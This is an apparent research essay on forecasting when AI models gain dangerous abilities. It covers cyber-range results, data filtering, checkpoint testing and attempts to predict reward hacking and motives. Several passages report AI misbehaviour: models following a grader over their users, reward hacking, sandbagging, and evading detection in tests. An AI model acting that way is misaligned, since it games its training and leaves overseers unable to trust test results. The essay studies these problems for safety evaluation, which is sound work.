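The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over simulated company networks of varying difficulty. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). Models beat the easier network before the hardest one, so someone who saw the first result had a reason to prepare for the second.

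With only two networks, however, a random order would have matched their difficulty half the time. The result is also weak evidence of how much notice there was. Eight months passed between April and the December report, but by 7 August OpenAI already suspected that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, so the real gap may have been closer to four months. The change between models was abrupt, since GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded on the hardest network. A finer measure, such as how far into the network a model got, might have shown whether Sol was close.

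The test was easier than a real attack would be because the institute switched off the models' safeguards, no one was actively defending the networks, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The earlier and later results come from different companies' models, so they don't show the order in which any one model learned to beat the networks.

The Chinese developer Moonshot ran an experiment that helps show how much hacking ability depends on training with cyberattack material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company removed such material from the model's training to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept 48 of the 57.5 points that the unfiltered one had gained, or about 83%.

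If the removed material had been a prerequisite, the score should have fallen sharply. The most likely explanation is that hacking draws mostly on general abilities, such as programming and working through long tasks, which a developer would not want to remove. The filter may also have missed some of the material. Either way, a forecaster who assumed that a model must train on cyberattack material to learn hacking would have been falsely reassured by its removal.

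Filtering has worked better for biology. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, described by Barez and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues removed text associated with biological hazards and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and adding it later by fine-tuning was difficult. Rathi and Radford later filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. This did less damage to wanted abilities and became more effective as model size increased across a hundredfold range.

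The two cases differ in ways that could explain the results. The biology experiments targeted specialised knowledge, which may be hard for a model to work out from other text, while a skill such as hacking may be easier to build from more general abilities. If so, a model's lack of knowledge would be a better basis for ruling out a hazard than its lack of a skill. But the biology models were also much smaller than frontier models, and a more capable model might reconstruct facts that a small one could not. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering still works for frontier models.

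### Hazards that no earlier model has had

All the orders in the earlier experiments came from models that had already learned the skills. No such record exists for a hazardous capability that no model has yet learned, so the developer has to guess its place in the order from what the task seems to involve.

Graded thresholds are a partial answer. In cyber offence, the second tier in OpenAI's framework covers models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and the third covers models that can do this against many critical systems with stronger protection. A model that can do the harder task can almost certainly do the easier one, so reaching the second tier can serve as a warning of the third. But this order comes largely from how the tiers are defined, and it does not guarantee that a model will spend any time in the second tier before reaching the third. If a model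 crossed both thresholds between two rounds of tests, the second tier would give no warning.

For biological and chemical weapons, even the order in which models will reach the tiers is uncertain. A model reaches the second tier by helping novices create known threats, and it can reach the third by helping an expert develop a new one. Because these are different kinds of help, a model could conceivably be a good research partner for an expert before it could reliably teach a beginner. A developer who waited for the second tier before testing for the third would be relying on the untested assumption that the second comes first.

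The problem is smaller for developers who are not in the lead. Once one company's model has developed a hazardous ability, the company could test its old checkpoints and share which abilities came first. Other developers could then watch for those abilities in their own runs, though they would need to check that the order carried over to a different training recipe. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their loss curves, which they had kept private.

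### One large run

A developer may train a model of a given size only once, and may not be able to tell from smaller models how much the timing of its learning would vary between seeds. In the Pythia runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied, the timing of internal stages was much less consistent at the largest size than at the smaller ones.

The objection is strongest against forecasts of exact dates. To rule a hazard out, a developer needs to know that the hazard depends on the prerequisite and does not follow it too quickly, but does not need to know how long either usually takes to appear. Even if the prerequisite appears only a few days before the hazard, the developer can pause training and investigate for as long as necessary, provided the tests are frequent enough to catch the prerequisite in time.

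How often to test depends on the length of the run. In Howe's small networks, the first alarm typically came about 85% of the way from the start of training to the capability's arrival. gw cites outside estimates that the largest runs last three to four months. If the same proportion held for a capability that arrived on day 100, the alarm would come on about day 85, and monthly tests could miss the gap completely. Weekly tests would leave at least a week to respond. There is no evidence that the proportion holds for hazards in frontier models, so this example only illustrates what a testing schedule would have to take into account.

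### What happens after pretraining

Most of the evidence about the order of learning in language models comes from pretraining, but later stages, especially reinforcement learning, can add a lot of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's data, pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the company's progress in that period came after pretraining.

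Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports this with three measures of progress. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. A forecaster who had watched only pretraining would have missed most of this progress. Lorica notes that developers who limited pretraining loss would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

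The natural response is to save and test checkpoints during the later stages too. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), using checkpoints of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each checkpoint that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another, then observed which it followed. Later checkpoints followed the grader more often.

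This is a good design, because a model that pleases its grader and one that serves its users behave the same until the grader and users disagree. The study shows that a worrying tendency can grow during reinforcement learning and that researchers can track it across checkpoints. But the evidence comes from one run, so it does not show how the trend would vary with the seed or the training tasks. The researchers also measured the tendency after it had developed and did not forecast it.

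Some forecasts cover later training. Barez and colleagues describe a statistical model by Abahana's group that predicts reward hacking, in which a model being trained gets high rewards while the quality of its work for users falls. The statistical model uses measurements such as how far the trained model has moved from its starting behaviour and how varied its outputs are. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, it ranked the first as riskier 82% of the time. That would help a developer decide which runs to inspect but still leave many misses or false alarms.

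Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice, come closer to the full four-step procedure. Movement along a vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in its trait. Researchers can use the vectors to flag harmful training examples before fine-tuning, or to limit the trait during fine-tuning, but someone has to name the trait in advance.

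### Forecasting motives

A dangerous capability does the most harm in a model that is inclined to use it. A research agenda from 2026, developmental cognitive interpretability, aims to forecast such inclinations. Its proponents describe a model in terms of goals, beliefs and preferences, and study how each stage of training changes them. They hope to predict how a model would behave in situations too dangerous to test, and after untried combinations of training stages.

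They first tried this on small networks that learned to reach a coloured shape in a maze. Each network was rewarded first for reaching one kind of object, such as a black plus sign, and then for reaching another, such as a red circle. The researchers then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one it chose. There were 24 combinations of colour and shape, and so 276 possible pairs. A single value v for each combination was enough to describe the choices well:

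probability of choosing A over B = e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B)).

If A has a value of 2 and B a value of 1, the network chooses A about 73% of the time. The researchers could calculate these values from the sequence of training goals, even for sequences they had not used to develop the method. This is a full forecast because it requires no measurement of the network being predicted.

The agenda depends on much stronger assumptions for language models. Their behaviour in unfamiliar situations has to follow from a manageable number of goals or preferences, and researchers have to be able to predict those from the training alone. The proponents say that nobody has yet directly shown that such prediction is possible in language models. A maze also contains only a few things that an agent could learn to pursue, whereas a language model could acquire a goal that nobody has listed. For now, researchers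 can use the agenda to study how motives develop, but not as a warning system.

### Abilities that tests miss

A negative result is reassuring only if the test would have found the ability. Park and colleagues' image models could draw things thousands of training steps before ordinary prompts could get them to do it. People may also find better tools or prompts for a language model after its developer has finished testing. OpenAI therefore treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do.

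In the earlier example, suppose the test misses the prerequisite in one in ten of the runs that have it. The alarm would then go off in 36 runs and not in the other 64, one of which would be hazardous, so a run with no alarm would still have about a 1.6% chance of being hazardous. Repeating the test would reduce this chance if the errors were independent, but a test that misses an ability at one checkpoint may well miss it at the next for the same reason.

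The errors may also become more common as models improve. The lowest of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control includes models that may subtly underperform when told to. The second includes models that can reliably avoid detection across many kinds of test. If such a model failed a test, that would be weak evidence that it lacked the ability, so ruling out a capability would work least well for the most concerning models.

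Developers can fine-tune a copy of the model on the prerequisite before testing it, which often reveals abilities that prompting alone does not. If it takes a thousand examples to reveal an ability at one checkpoint and only a hundred at a later one, the model is probably getting closer to using that ability without help. Probes can provide a separate check, since they do not depend on the model's answers.

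Some harmful behaviour is too rare to show up in an ordinary test but likely to occur among millions of users. Barez and colleagues describe a way to estimate this risk from a small sample. Jones and colleagues measured how likely a model was to produce a harmful answer to each of many queries, and found that the highest probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. They could therefore estimate the risk for up to a thousand times as many queries. The method can only extend a pattern already present in the sample, so it would not reveal a capability that none of the queries came close to eliciting.

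When the evidence remains unclear, a developer must decide which error to risk. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.
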